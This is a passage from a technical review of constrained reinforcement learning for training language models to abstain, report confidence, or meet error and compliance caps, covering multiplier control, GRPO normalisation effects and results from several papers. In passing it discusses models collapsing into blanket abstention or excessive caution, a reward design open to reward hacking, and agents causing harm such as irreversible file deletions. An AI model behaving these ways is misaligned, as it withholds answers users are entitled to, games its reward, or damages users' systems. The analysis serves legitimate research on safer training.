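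A KL anchor turns the jump at 1.5 into a steep slope, which spans only about 0.023 units of λ at the anchor strength of 0.001 used earlier. At the desired answering rate of 37.5%, b is about 7.5, nearly 40 times its value in the table. If k is still 0.05, avoiding oscillation requires η below about 0.0017, and at that value λ would need about 12,000 updates to rise from 0 to 1.5. Real question sets with a continuous spread of correctness probabilities would be easier to control, because fewer questions would be at the threshold.

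### Noise in the measured error rate

The loop estimates the error rate W from 512 responses, 8 to each of 64 questions. If the responses were all independent, an error rate of 8% would have a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92/512), or 1.2 percentage points. If the eight responses to each question were either all wrong or all not wrong, the batch would contain only 64 independent observations, and the standard error would be 3.4 points.

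Actual batches fall between these limits. Suppose the model in the example answers each 0.60 question 37.5% of the time and its responses to each question are independent. Responses to the same question still resemble each other because some questions are harder than others, and the standard error is about 1.5 points. When the true error rate is 1 point above the cap, the measured error rate would then fall below the cap in about a quarter of batches, moving λ in the wrong direction.

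With a small step size, most of this noise averages out. At η = 0.1, each update adds a random error of about 0.0015 to λ, which would accumulate to 0.015 over 100 updates if nothing corrected it. That is small compared with a λ of 1.5, but it is most of the 0.023 change in λ that separates answering nearly all of the 0.60 group from answering nearly none of it. Averaging the measured rate over ten batches would reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points if the policy did not change, but it would also add a delay, which makes oscillation more likely.

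### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues noticed that the standard rule is what engineers call integral control, since λ is proportional to the sum of past violations. Industrial controllers commonly add two other terms, and the result is PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest increase in the error rate).

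The proportional term raises λ as soon as errors exceed the cap and lowers it as soon as they fall, without waiting for the sum to change. The derivative term raises λ when the error rate is rising, even if the rate is still below the cap. Stooke and colleagues set this term to zero when errors fall, so it never weakens the penalty.

In the linear model, K_I plays the role of η, and a proportional term changes the equation to

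x″ + k(1 + bK_P)x′ + kbηx = 0.

The friction grows by a factor of 1 + bK_P and the rest of the equation stays the same. For the last row of the table, with η = 1, setting K_P to 5 doubles the friction, so each swing is 16% as large as the one before instead of 44%. Oscillation stops at K_P = 15. The equilibrium does not move, because the proportional term is zero when the violation is zero.

Noise limits how large K_P can be. The integral term averages over many batches, but the proportional term passes the latest measurement directly into λ. With K_P = 15, a standard error of 1.5 points in the measured error rate moves λ by about 0.23. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms.

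They tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With integral control alone, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the tasks. For a four-legged robot pressing buttons, adding a proportional term (K_P = 1) to the integral term (K_I = 0.01) removed the oscillation at four different cost limits while keeping rewards high. Raising K_I alone also made the oscillations smaller and shorter, but at high values the robot earned less reward, apparently because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term widened the range of K_I values that worked well.

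A later comparison was less favourable. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with fixed multipliers, the projected-gradient rule, and a rule with proportional and integral terms. They measured the fraction of time the robot exceeded its cost limit after first reaching it.

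| Task | Gradient rule | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The proportional-integral rule gave smoother multipliers in all four tasks but fewer violations in only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the rule shifts the stability problem to the choice of settings. They tried only one combination of settings, 0.0001 for both terms, while the gradient rule had a step size of 0.035. Some of the smoothness may therefore have come from the multiplier changing more slowly, which could also explain why the robot never reached the limit in the Goal task.

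Their comparison with fixed multipliers supports learning λ. They tried 25 fixed values per task, and the best value varied widely between tasks. The gradient rule matched the best fixed value in two tasks and earned more reward in the other two. A learned multiplier that starts near zero lets the robot first learn to earn reward and then corrects its violations, whereas a fixed one restrains it from the start. The same order could help abstention training, because a model could get better at answering before the penalty grew large.

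*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates the disturbances affecting the cost and compensates for them. The integral and PID rules are special cases of this controller. Its experiments, like the others in this line of work, used simulated environments. These experiments show that damping works on a learned multiplier but give little guidance on the settings for a language model.

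### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues propose an optimistic method for language models. At each step, it predicts the next policy and multiplier, then makes the actual update to each using the predicted value of the other. If the policy and multiplier are circling an equilibrium, these updates account for where each is heading and so pull both inwards.

An example with one question and two possible responses illustrates the difference between ordinary and optimistic updates. The first response earns more reward, but the policy may choose it at most 30% of the time. With equal step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary updates oscillated without settling, while the optimistic updates converged to the solution.

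Under the paper's main theorem, the last iterate converges at a geometric rate, meaning that a bound on its distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The theorem requires strict feasibility, bounded rewards, a KL anchor, and a reference model that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. It also requires the method to find the exact best policy among all possible policies at each step. For a network with adjustable weights, the theorem needs further assumptions about how smoothly the policy changes with the weights and the size of the errors in each update. The final policy then approaches a neighbourhood of the best solution the network can represent, whose size depends on the update errors and the minimum probability.

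The minimum-probability assumption is strong for abstention. The theorem's version for networks applies it to the trained policy as well as the reference model, which excludes by assumption any policy whose chance of answering approaches zero. The theorem therefore does not show that optimistic updates prevent blanket abstention.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful subject to a constraint on harmful responses. They deliberately chose large step sizes that made the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint and scored higher on helpfulness and safety. The result is encouraging, but the test does not show how the methods compare when the ordinary one has well-chosen step sizes.

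In that experiment, only the multiplier's update was optimistic. The program replaced the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1) and applied it to log λ. These steps add up to the sum of all gradients so far, plus the latest one again, so the rule is proportional-integral control with K_P equal to K_I. In the linear model with η = 1 and b = 0.2, the same change applied to λ itself would increase the friction by only a fifth. Choosing K_P separately can add far more damping, but the designer then has another setting to tune.

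### Changing the cost and limiting the multiplier

A constraint can also push the policy past its target because of how the cost is defined. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to keep their average response length within a token budget. Their first cost was the response's length relative to the budget, so whenever λ was positive, shortening a response improved its score, even if it was already well within the budget. Responses became extremely short and training became unstable.

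Their solution penalizes the policy only for tokens beyond the budget, but updates the multiplier using the average length of all responses, including the short ones. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way for 300 steps used an average of 2,462 tokens per response, down from 5,176, while its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%.

With this change, the policy no longer optimises the original Lagrangian, so in theory it can lose reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most the budget divided by the maximum response length, for an idealised version with exact averages and an exactly optimal policy at each step. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, this bound allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the small measured loss is much better evidence for the method.

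Liu and colleagues' length penalty does not transfer directly to an error cap, because a response can exceed a token budget by varying amounts but is either wrong or not, and an abstention already receives no penalty. Their second safeguard, a ceiling on λ, is easier to adapt. They set it low enough that a correct but long response always scores higher than a wrong one within the budget.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its ceiling by testing fixed multipliers of 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and so on, and taking the largest at which the agent still keeps more than 75% of the reward it earns with no penalty. For the example population, with correct answers as the reward, this would give a ceiling of 1. The ideal policy is correct on 57% of questions when it answers everything, 47% at a multiplier of 1, and only 35% at 3. But at λ = 1 the error rate is 13%,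 so the multiplier would stay at its ceiling and the model would never meet an 8% cap.

### When a rising multiplier causes blanket abstention

A multiplier that rises during abstention training may also trigger the collapse that Che and colleagues found, in which a model that would lower its score by answering every question stops answering even the easy ones. Their experiments held λ fixed, so this is an inference from their mechanism and the update rules.

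In the example, a model that answers every question loses points on average once λ exceeds 0.57/0.43, or about 1.33. An 8% cap requires a multiplier of 1.5, so λ has to enter this range even if it never overshoots. Such a model loses 0.075 points per question at λ = 1.5, and 0.72 if λ overshoots to 3.

The effect of raising λ past 1.33 depends on whether the model has already learned to decline the 0.40 and 0.10 groups. If it has, the three groups it still answers all earn positive scores at λ = 1.4, averaging 0.88, 0.52 and 0.04 per question, so training doesn't push the gate closed on them. If the model still treats all five groups alike, its average score is negative and the shared gate starts to close. A multiplier that rises slowly from zero could therefore be safer than a penalty fixed at 1.5 from the start, since it gives the model time to learn which questions to decline while answering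 everything still earns a positive average score.

A fast multiplier removes this advantage. With errors at 43%, λ passes 1.33 after 38 updates at η = 0.1, but after only 4 at η = 1. A strong proportional term raises λ even faster. With K_P = 5, which doubled the friction in the linear model, the initial violation of 35 points raises λ to 1.75 before the integral term has accumulated anything.

Under an 8% cap, the multiplier λ can rise more than four times as fast as it can fall, because the error rate can exceed the cap by 35 points but can fall below it by at most 8. If the model stops answering when λ is 3, the projected-gradient rule with η = 0.1 needs about 210 updates to bring λ back to 1.33. In Che and colleagues' experiments with a fixed penalty of 4.5, the median probability of answering an easy question fell below 1% within ten updates.

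Lowering λ then makes the reward favour answering again, but its effect on the model remains weak. When the model answers one question in 10,000, the saturation factor is 2,500 times smaller than when it answers half of them. With batches of 512 responses, only about one batch in 20 would contain an answer, and the rest would provide no reward signal in favour of answering.

Meanwhile λ would continue towards zero. If the model eventually started answering again, it would face almost no penalty for errors, and the cycle could repeat. The multiplicative rule would make the penalty especially slow to recover. At η = 0.1, a thousand updates without errors would divide λ by about 3,000, and returning it to its earlier value would take about 230 updates even with errors at 43%.

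A ceiling on λ just below 1.33 would keep it out of the danger range, but the ideal policy would then be wrong on 13% of questions. The designer would have to relax the cap, remove some of the hardest training questions, or teach the model to distinguish the groups before allowing λ to rise further. Logging coverage separately on easy questions would help detect a collapse early. The error rate alone would not reveal one, because a model that has stopped answering still meets the cap.

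### Feedback without a set point

The ad hoc rules described earlier are feedback loops too. UCPO rewards abstention less as the model abstains more, and AWA-RL adjusts the abstention reward when the recent rate differs from the expected one. But they lack a set point, a value that the designer chooses and the controller maintains. Under UCPO, abstention settles at a rate that depends on the model's accuracy. A positive multiplier, by contrast, stops drifting only when the measured error rate averages ε, whatever the model's accuracy.

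The multiplier can do this because it accumulates violations, but that accumulation can also make it overshoot. A rule that reacts only to current responses is closer to a proportional term on its own. In the linear model, such a rule can't oscillate, but it settles away from the target. For example, the error rate would have to stay 3 percentage points above the cap to hold λ at 1.5 with a proportional strength of 50.

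Some intermediate designs make the same trade-off. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the accumulated violation with a weighted average, because the sum grew too fast when the constraint was tight and the starting policy was unsafe. The average prevents a large early violation from inflating λ for long, but it decays once the violation disappears, so it can't by itself maintain the penalty needed to keep errors at the cap.

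Other ad hoc rules adjust the reward in the wrong direction. Under *KARL* and *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, more abstention raises the reward for abstaining. An error cap does the opposite. More abstention means fewer errors and a lower λ, which makes answering more attractive as long as the model still samples some answers.

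## Multipliers under group-normalised advantages

The control loop changes λ and waits for the error rate to change. Under GRPO, however, dividing by the group's standard deviation can weaken or cancel the effect of λ. The multiplier in the training log may therefore differ from the penalty that affects the model's updates.

### When the size of the penalty cancels

Take a group of G responses with one answer and G − 1 abstentions. If the answer earns r, the group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

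(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1),

with the same sign as r. Che and colleagues point out that the size of the penalty has dropped out. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer gets +2.65 and a lone wrong one −2.65, whether λ is 0.1 or 100.

On average, the push towards answering is then proportional to q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above 0.5. The effective penalty is therefore 1 for every positive λ. At λ = 4.5 the threshold should be 0.82, but these groups train the model to answer questions with q between 0.50 and 0.82, where answering loses score on average. At λ = 0.1, by contrast, the threshold should be 0.09, but these groups discourage answering whenever q is below 0.5.

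Normalisation cancels the size of λ in any group with only two different rewards. A group of wrong answers and abstentions has the same advantages at any positive λ, and so does a group of correct and wrong answers. The size of λ affects the advantages only in groups with all three outcomes.

How much this matters depends on how often the model answers a question. When a large group contains many answers, the division changes the size of the update but not its direction, so the intended threshold still holds. Che and colleagues find that the behaviour changes at an answering rate of about 1/G, below which most groups contain at most one answer. For a question with q between 0.5 and the intended threshold, training discourages answering when the rate is above roughly 1/G and encourages it when the rate is below, so the rate settles at a level roughly proportional to 1/G.

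The distortion disappears at λ = 1, where the effective penalty equals the intended one. Many abstention experiments could not have revealed it because they use rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Adding an abstention bonus does not avoid the problem. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for abstaining should give a threshold of 0.65, but the threshold is again 0.5 in groups where one response answers and the rest abstain.

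### Tests of the cancelled penalty

Che and colleagues enumerated every possible group at penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9, and the formula matched to three decimal places. They then trained a four-parameter gate on a fixed signal from Qwen2.5 1.5B, using answers they had already graded, with groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. At low answering rates, the push did not depend on the penalty at any setting they tried. The answering rate at which the behaviour changed was 3.79 times lower with the larger groups, close to the predicted factor of 4. Their full-model runs left out the division, so they do not test whether GRPO cancels the penalty when training a whole model to abstain.

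Experiments on other tasks show the same cancellation in fully trained models. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on text-based household tasks with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, this reward was almost the only difference between the attempts, and the division scaled it up to full size. Changing its coefficient tenfold had no clear effect on the size of the advantages, and task success ended at 1% or less each time. Removing only the division restored success to the level reached without the extra reward.

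In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tasks occasionally contain a hidden hazard, such as an irreversible file deletion. They trained three models with GRPO in groups of 32, where a lone violation's advantage approaches −√31 as the penalty grows. Multiplying all negative rewards by eight reduced the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm by only 3 to 5 percentage points, from about 99%. This is partly because the penalty does not affect groups without a violation, where training continues to reward the riskier shortcut.

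### Combining rewards or combining advantages

Training on a constrained program requires combining the objective and the cost into one signal. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares two ways of doing this. Let R be the reward and C the cost, with weights λ_R and λ_C that add to 1. The ratio λ_C/λ_R acts as the error penalty λ, so a penalty of 1.5 corresponds to λ_R = 0.4 and λ_C = 0.6.

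The first way combines the rewards and then normalises them:

S = λ_R R − λ_C C, advantage = (S − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S).

The second normalises each component and then combines the advantages:

advantage = λ_R (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) − λ_C (C − mean of C) / (standard deviation of C).

In the first formula, both components share a denominator that depends on the weights. Girgis and colleagues prove that, as a result, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. They show that the first method is equivalent to the second if each weight is multiplied by its component's standard deviation and divided by the standard deviation of S. *TIAR* found a similar coupling when it changed the abstention reward before normalisation.

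The table shows the effect for a group with four correct answers, one wrong answer and three abstentions. It gives the advantage of an answer minus that of an abstention, with the reward's weight fixed at 1 for simplicity.

| Method | Answer | λ = 1.5 | λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine rewards first | Correct | +1.21 | +0.57 |
| Combine rewards first | Wrong | −1.81 | −2.59 |
| Normalise separately | Correct | +2.00 | +2.00 |
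| Normalise separately | Wrong | −4.54 | −13.61 |

Tripling λ should triple the penalty for an error and leave the reward for a correct answer unchanged. Normalising the rewards separately achieves this. When they are combined before normalisation, the penalty grows by less than 50%, and the advantage of a correct answer over an abstention falls by more than 50%.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise rewards separately, but they choose the weights by hand. They warn that such weights may not have the intended effect when one objective is much easier than another, because the model may pursue the easy one regardless of the weights.

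### Results on a gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first tested both methods on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while spending at most 1% of its time on lava and at most 1% with a low battery. With the rewards combined first, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Normalising separately let the rates rise towards their limits, which helped the agent reach the goal, and results varied less across five random seeds. In another test, with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 almost eliminated lava visits when the rewards were combined first, as expected from the cancellation when a penalty is small.

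The second test used NAVSIM-v2, a simulated driving benchmark. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to avoid collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The overall score runs from 0 to 1. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car starts slightly out of position. The comparison method, PPO-Lagrangian, also learns its multipliers but gets its baseline from a second model.

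| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Stayed on the road, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Combine rewards first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Normalise separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Separate normalisation scored best in stage 1, and PPO-Lagrangian scored best in stage 2. PPO-Lagrangian also avoided at-fault collisions more often in both stages, although its cars made less progress along the route. When the rewards were combined before normalisation, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the model never reached the 99% target. It continued to improve its progress along the route, even though the weight on that objective was close to zero.

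On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the objective was to write short solutions. The constraints required valid formatting and whole-number answers 99% of the time, and a minimum accuracy that depended on model size.

| Model size | Minimum accuracy | Combine rewards first | Normalise separately | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3B | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
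| 7B | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

At all three sizes, separate normalisation was more accurate than combining the rewards first. At 7B, the gap was more than 15 points, and the model trained on combined rewards wrote solutions less than half as long. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate at that size and wrote longer solutions (328 tokens on average, against 257). Girgis and colleagues report that all the models met their targets on the training problems and describe the drop on test problems as small, but it was at least 3.8 points in every case and reached 25.8 points for PPO-Lagrangian at 3B.

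Dong and colleagues got weaker results from a baseline they attribute to Girgis and colleagues. On their main benchmark, harm still occurred in 97–99% of hazardous episodes, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO. On a second benchmark, the baseline reduced harm for two models, from 99% to 68% and from 86% to 72%, but increased it for the third, from 86% to 91%. These runs lasted only 40 and 20 training steps, which may have been too few for the multiplier to rise far.

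### Separate normalisation applied to abstention

None of these experiments trained a model to abstain, so the following is derived from the formulas. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. When either R or C has the same value for every response in a group, that component's advantage is zero.

In a group with one answer, a correct answer now gets +√(G − 1) and a wrong one gets −λ√(G − 1). The average push towards answering is proportional to q − λ(1 − q), which is positive when q is above the intended threshold, λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4.5, this threshold is again 0.82.

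But separate normalisation distorts the penalty in groups with more answers. In the group with four correct answers, one error and three abstentions, the standard deviation is 0.5 for R and 0.33 for C. Dividing C by the smaller number magnifies it, so the effective penalty is 1.51λ. With one correct answer and four errors, the effective penalty is 0.66λ. The method therefore penalises errors more heavily on questions the model usually gets right than on those it usually gets wrong.

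The distortion can be large. When the model answers only a small share of the time, but groups are big enough that each still contains many answers, the threshold approaches λ²/(1 + λ²). At λ = 4.5 that is 0.95, so the model would learn to withhold answers that are 90% likely to be right. Combining the rewards before normalising would keep the correct threshold of 0.82 in these groups. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

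### Leaving out the division

A third option is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division. Che and colleagues show that the average push is then proportional to (1 + λ)q − λ at any answering rate, so the threshold stays as intended. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their logic-puzzle models this way.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division works as an adaptive step size. Without it, each error pushes the policy three times as hard when λ rises from 1.5 to 4.5, so a learned multiplier also changes how fast the model learns. Liu and colleagues trained a tool-calling model without the division. It learned to make correct calls as well as under GRPO but did not reliably learn the required format. For a single cap on errors, omitting the division still looks simplest, because it is the only one of the three methods that preserves the threshold in every case.

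### What the control loop can correct

The loop that enforces an error cap adjusts λ according to the measured error rate, so it can correct a steady distortion of the penalty even if λ no longer has its textbook meaning. For example, if normalisation halves the penalty's effect, errors stay above the cap and λ rises until it has doubled.

In the example population, the best policy under an 8% cap answers all questions in the 0.95 and 0.80 groups and 37.5% of those in the 0.60 group. Suppose each question has its own gate, training draws eight responses per question, and there is no KL anchor. Enumerating the possible sets of eight responses gives the λ at which the push on the 0.60 questions is zero when the policy answers 37.5% of them.

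| Method | λ needed for 8% errors |
|---|---|
| No division | 1.5 |
| Combine rewards first | about 2.3 |
| Normalise separately | about 1.4 |

All three give the same policy, but a designer who saw λ = 2.3 in the log would wrongly infer a threshold of 0.70. A ceiling of 2 on the multiplier would prevent the model from meeting the cap, even though 2 is well above the theoretical value of 1.5.

Combining the rewards first also means that, at λ = 2.3, training encourages answers to the 0.60 questions when the model answers fewer than 37.5% of them and discourages answers when it answers more. This should dampen the switching between error rates of 5% and 13% described earlier.

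The loop fails when raising λ further has almost no effect. In the same calculation with the rewards combined first, even an unlimited penalty leaves the model answering about 15% of the 0.60 questions, because groups with a single answer still encourage answering. On the 0.80 questions, groups with no errors outweigh the rest, so training favours answering at any penalty. The error rate therefore cannot fall below about 6.2%. Under a 5% cap, λ would rise indefinitely and the model would stay above the cap, much as the road-keeping multiplier did in the driving test. Larger groups would lower this floor, and the other two methods do not have one.

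The same problem can delay recovery from blanket abstention, because recovery depends on answering becoming more attractive as λ falls. When the rewards are combined first, nearly every group that contains an answer contains only one, so the threshold stays at 0.5 until λ is almost zero. Under the other two methods, the threshold falls gradually with λ.

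## Results from constrained training of language models

The search agent Deliberative Searcher was trained with a learned multiplier and a stated target, much as an error cap would require. It answers every question but attaches a confidence score to each answer, so a reader can treat low-confidence answers as abstentions. Two other projects, one on instruction-following and one on customer-service agents, provide more direct evidence on whether models meet their targets and whether fixed penalties do worse.

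### A minimum on reliability

To answer a question, the model reasons, runs searches, chooses documents to read in full and then replies. It states its confidence from 0 to 10 along the way and again with the final answer, but only the final score affects the reward. Yin and colleagues count a score of 5 or more as confident. They set the minimum reliability at 90%, where reliability is the share of responses that are either right and confident or wrong and unconfident.

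The reward is

format × (0.1 × format + 0.9 × correct + λ × reliable),

where format, correct and reliable are each 1 or 0. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The others earn the following.

| Answer | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 + λ | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 + λ |

The multiplier λ starts at 0.01. After each policy update, the program multiplies it by exp(0.1 × (0.9 − measured reliability)), so λ rises whenever reliability is below 90%.

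Raising this multiplier, λ, only gives reliability more weight relative to correctness; it does not make the ideal policy more cautious, as raising an error penalty does. If an answer is correct with probability q, stating high confidence adds λq to the expected reward and stating low confidence adds λ(1 − q). High confidence is therefore better when q is above 0.5, whatever the value of λ.

A graded version of the reliability term, 1 − |confidence/10 − correct|, gave similar results to the original version. Its expected value is linear in the stated confidence, so the model maximizes it by reporting 10 when its chance of being right, q, is above 0.5 and 0 when q is below 0.5. Neither version gives the model a reason to report 7 when it has a 70% chance of being right.

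Training used GRPO with five responses per question and a KL anchor of 0.001. The training questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which all require combining facts from several documents, and the model searched a stored copy of Wikipedia. The researchers tested the model on the same three datasets and on two harder ones, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, with live Google searches.

### From 54% to 2%

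The paper's main result is a fall in the rate of confident errors, which it calls the false-certain rate. The table gives averages over the five test sets. R1-Searcher is another group's 7B search model, and its training did not cover confidence.

| Model | Correct | Reliable | Wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher 7B | 34% | 46% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 21% | 52% | 48% |
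| Deliberative Searcher 7B | 35% | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, untrained | 31% | 58% | 41% |
| Deliberative Searcher 72B | 48% | 75% | 9% |

In July 2025 Yin and colleagues withdrew a preprint of this work a day after first posting it, explaining that inconsistent base models made its comparisons unfair. The published paper includes results for the untrained Qwen models from which the two Deliberative Searchers started, so each can be compared with its own base model. Against these baselines, confident errors still fell from 48% to 2% at 7B and from 41% to 9% at 72B.

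Better searching could explain some of the improvement, so the researchers also gave the untrained 7B model the documents that the trained model had found. On the three familiar question sets, the untrained model was confidently wrong on 41% of questions and the trained model on 5%. On the two harder sets, the rates were 60% and 1%. Most of the drop in confident errors therefore came from changes in how the model used the documents and reported its confidence.

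### The correct answers given without confidence

The paper reports accuracy, reliability and confident errors, which are enough to calculate the share of responses in each of the four combinations of correctness and confidence. For example, the share that is correct but unconfident is 100% minus reliability minus confident errors. The paper rounds its figures, so each entry below could be off by about a percentage point.

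| Test set and model | Correct, confident | Correct, unconfident | Wrong, confident | Wrong, unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: R1-Searcher 7B | 56% | 1% | 35% | 8% |
| HotpotQA: Deliberative Searcher 7B | 32% | 30% | 5% | 33% |
| HotpotQA: Deliberative Searcher 72B | 53% | 14% | 10% | 23% |
| GAIA: R1-Searcher 7B | 20% | 0% | 65% | 15% |
| GAIA: Deliberative Searcher 7B | 5% | 10% | 1% | 84% |
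| GAIA: Deliberative Searcher 72B | 19% | 16% | 6% | 59% |

A user who accepted only confident answers would get them for 37% of HotpotQA questions and about 6% of GAIA questions from the 7B model, and for 63% and 25% from the 72B model. Averaged over all five test sets, coverage would be about 15% for the 7B model and 40% for the 72B model, compared with 87% for R1-Searcher.

Much of the fall in the rate of confident errors, from 54% to 2%, came from expressing high confidence less often. About 62% of R1-Searcher's confident answers were wrong. If it had kept its high confidence on a random 15% of questions and lowered it on the rest, the rate would have fallen to about 9%. The remaining fall to 2% required the model to be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

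The trained models could, to some extent, distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the 7B model was right on about 86% of its confident answers and 48% of the others. The confidence scores were also useful for combining several sampled answers to the same question. With votes weighted by confidence, the 72B model needed 4 samples to match the 61.1% accuracy of an unweighted vote over 16.

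The answers that the 7B model marked as doubtful were correct 48% of the time, which is a high rate for such answers. The reward favours low confidence only when q, the chance that an answer is correct, is below 0.5, so the ideal policy would produce a 48% average only if q were just under 0.5 for nearly all of these answers. The 7B model was probably more cautious than its reward justified. The figure for the 72B model was 38%, which is easier to reconcile with the ideal policy.

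To limit confident errors without losing so many confident correct answers, the designers could have made confident correct answers the objective. The actual reward gives a correct answer the basic 1 point whether or not the model is confident, so only the reliability term encourages confidence.

### A target of 90% and a result of 75%

Average reliability on the test questions was 75% for both models and for a third version built on a 70B DeepSeek model, so all three missed the 90% target. The 7B model came closest to the target on GAIA, where a model that never expressed confidence would have done nearly as well.

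On the other test sets, a model that always reports high confidence likewise has a reliability equal to its accuracy, and one that always reports low confidence has a reliability equal to its error rate. The 7B model beat the better of these two strategies by only 1 to 4 points on each set, while the 72B model beat it by 8 to 13 points.

The target may have been impossible to reach. In the five-group example population, the best policy is confident on the first three groups and unconfident on the 0.40 and 0.10 groups. Its reliability is the average of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90, or 77%. No choice of confidence scores can raise reliability further unless the answers change.

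If the target is unreachable, λ keeps growing. Once λ passes 0.9, a wrong answer without confidence gets a higher reward than a correct one without confidence, which makes reward hacking possible. The paper plots λ during training but doesn't give its values, so it is unclear how close λ came to 0.9.

In practice, the multiplier gradually increased the weight on reliability but did not hold reliability at the 90% target. Although both models averaged 75% reliability, the 7B model was confident on 15% of questions and the 72B model on 40%.

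### One fixed weight for comparison

An appendix compares the learned multiplier with a fixed weight of 0.1, with all other training settings the same. Around step 100, the fixed-weight model began reporting low confidence on everything, while the learned-multiplier model continued to report different confidence for different answers. Yin and colleagues describe the fixed-weight result as a catastrophic failure and argue that learning the weight avoids a compute-intensive search for a good value.

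Before training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B correctly answered only 33% of HotpotQA questions, 33% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 12% of MuSiQue questions. A model that is usually wrong and cannot yet distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gains the most reliability by always reporting low confidence. This collapse resembles the blanket abstention that Che and colleagues studied, but the model still attempts every question and can keep improving its answers.

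The reason the learned multiplier avoided the collapse is less clear. If reliability stayed near 60%, λ would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 in about 77 updates, so it would exceed the fixed weight by step 100. Starting small may have helped by letting the model improve its answers before reliability had much weight. A multiplier that starts near zero can help simulated robots in the same way.

GRPO weakens this explanation, however. When all five responses to a question are wrong and correctly formatted, the only possible rewards are 0.1 and 0.1 + λ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels λ, so the push towards low confidence is as strong at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 0.1. A small λ can protect against this push only in groups with both right and wrong answers.

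The failure of one fixed weight does not show that fixed weights fail in general, and the researchers accept that a suitable one may exist. Sweeping weights from 0.01 to 1 with several random seeds would have been a much better test. A preset schedule that raised the weight at the same pace as the learned multiplier would also have helped to separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of starting with a small weight.

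### A compliance target that the models met

Developers often give a chatbot a system prompt, standing instructions that take priority over a user's requests. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to be as useful as possible to the user while keeping average compliance with the system prompt at 0.7 or higher. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each response from 0 to 1 for compliance and, separately, for usefulness. In half of the 2,000 pairs of prompts, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt.

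The researchers started the multiplier at 2 and updated it with the additive rule, using a running average of compliance to reduce noise. Like Girgis and colleagues, they normalised the two scores separately within each group of four responses before combining them.

On 200 test prompts, average compliance was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all five models, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These results were much closer to the target than Deliberative Searcher's. Compliance was lower on conflicting prompts (0.68 to 0.70) than on the others (0.72 to 0.77), so the easier prompts made up for the harder ones in the average.

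The next table shows the cost on conflicting prompts. Each cell gives compliance, then usefulness.

| Model | Trained for usefulness only | Trained for compliance only | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.56 |

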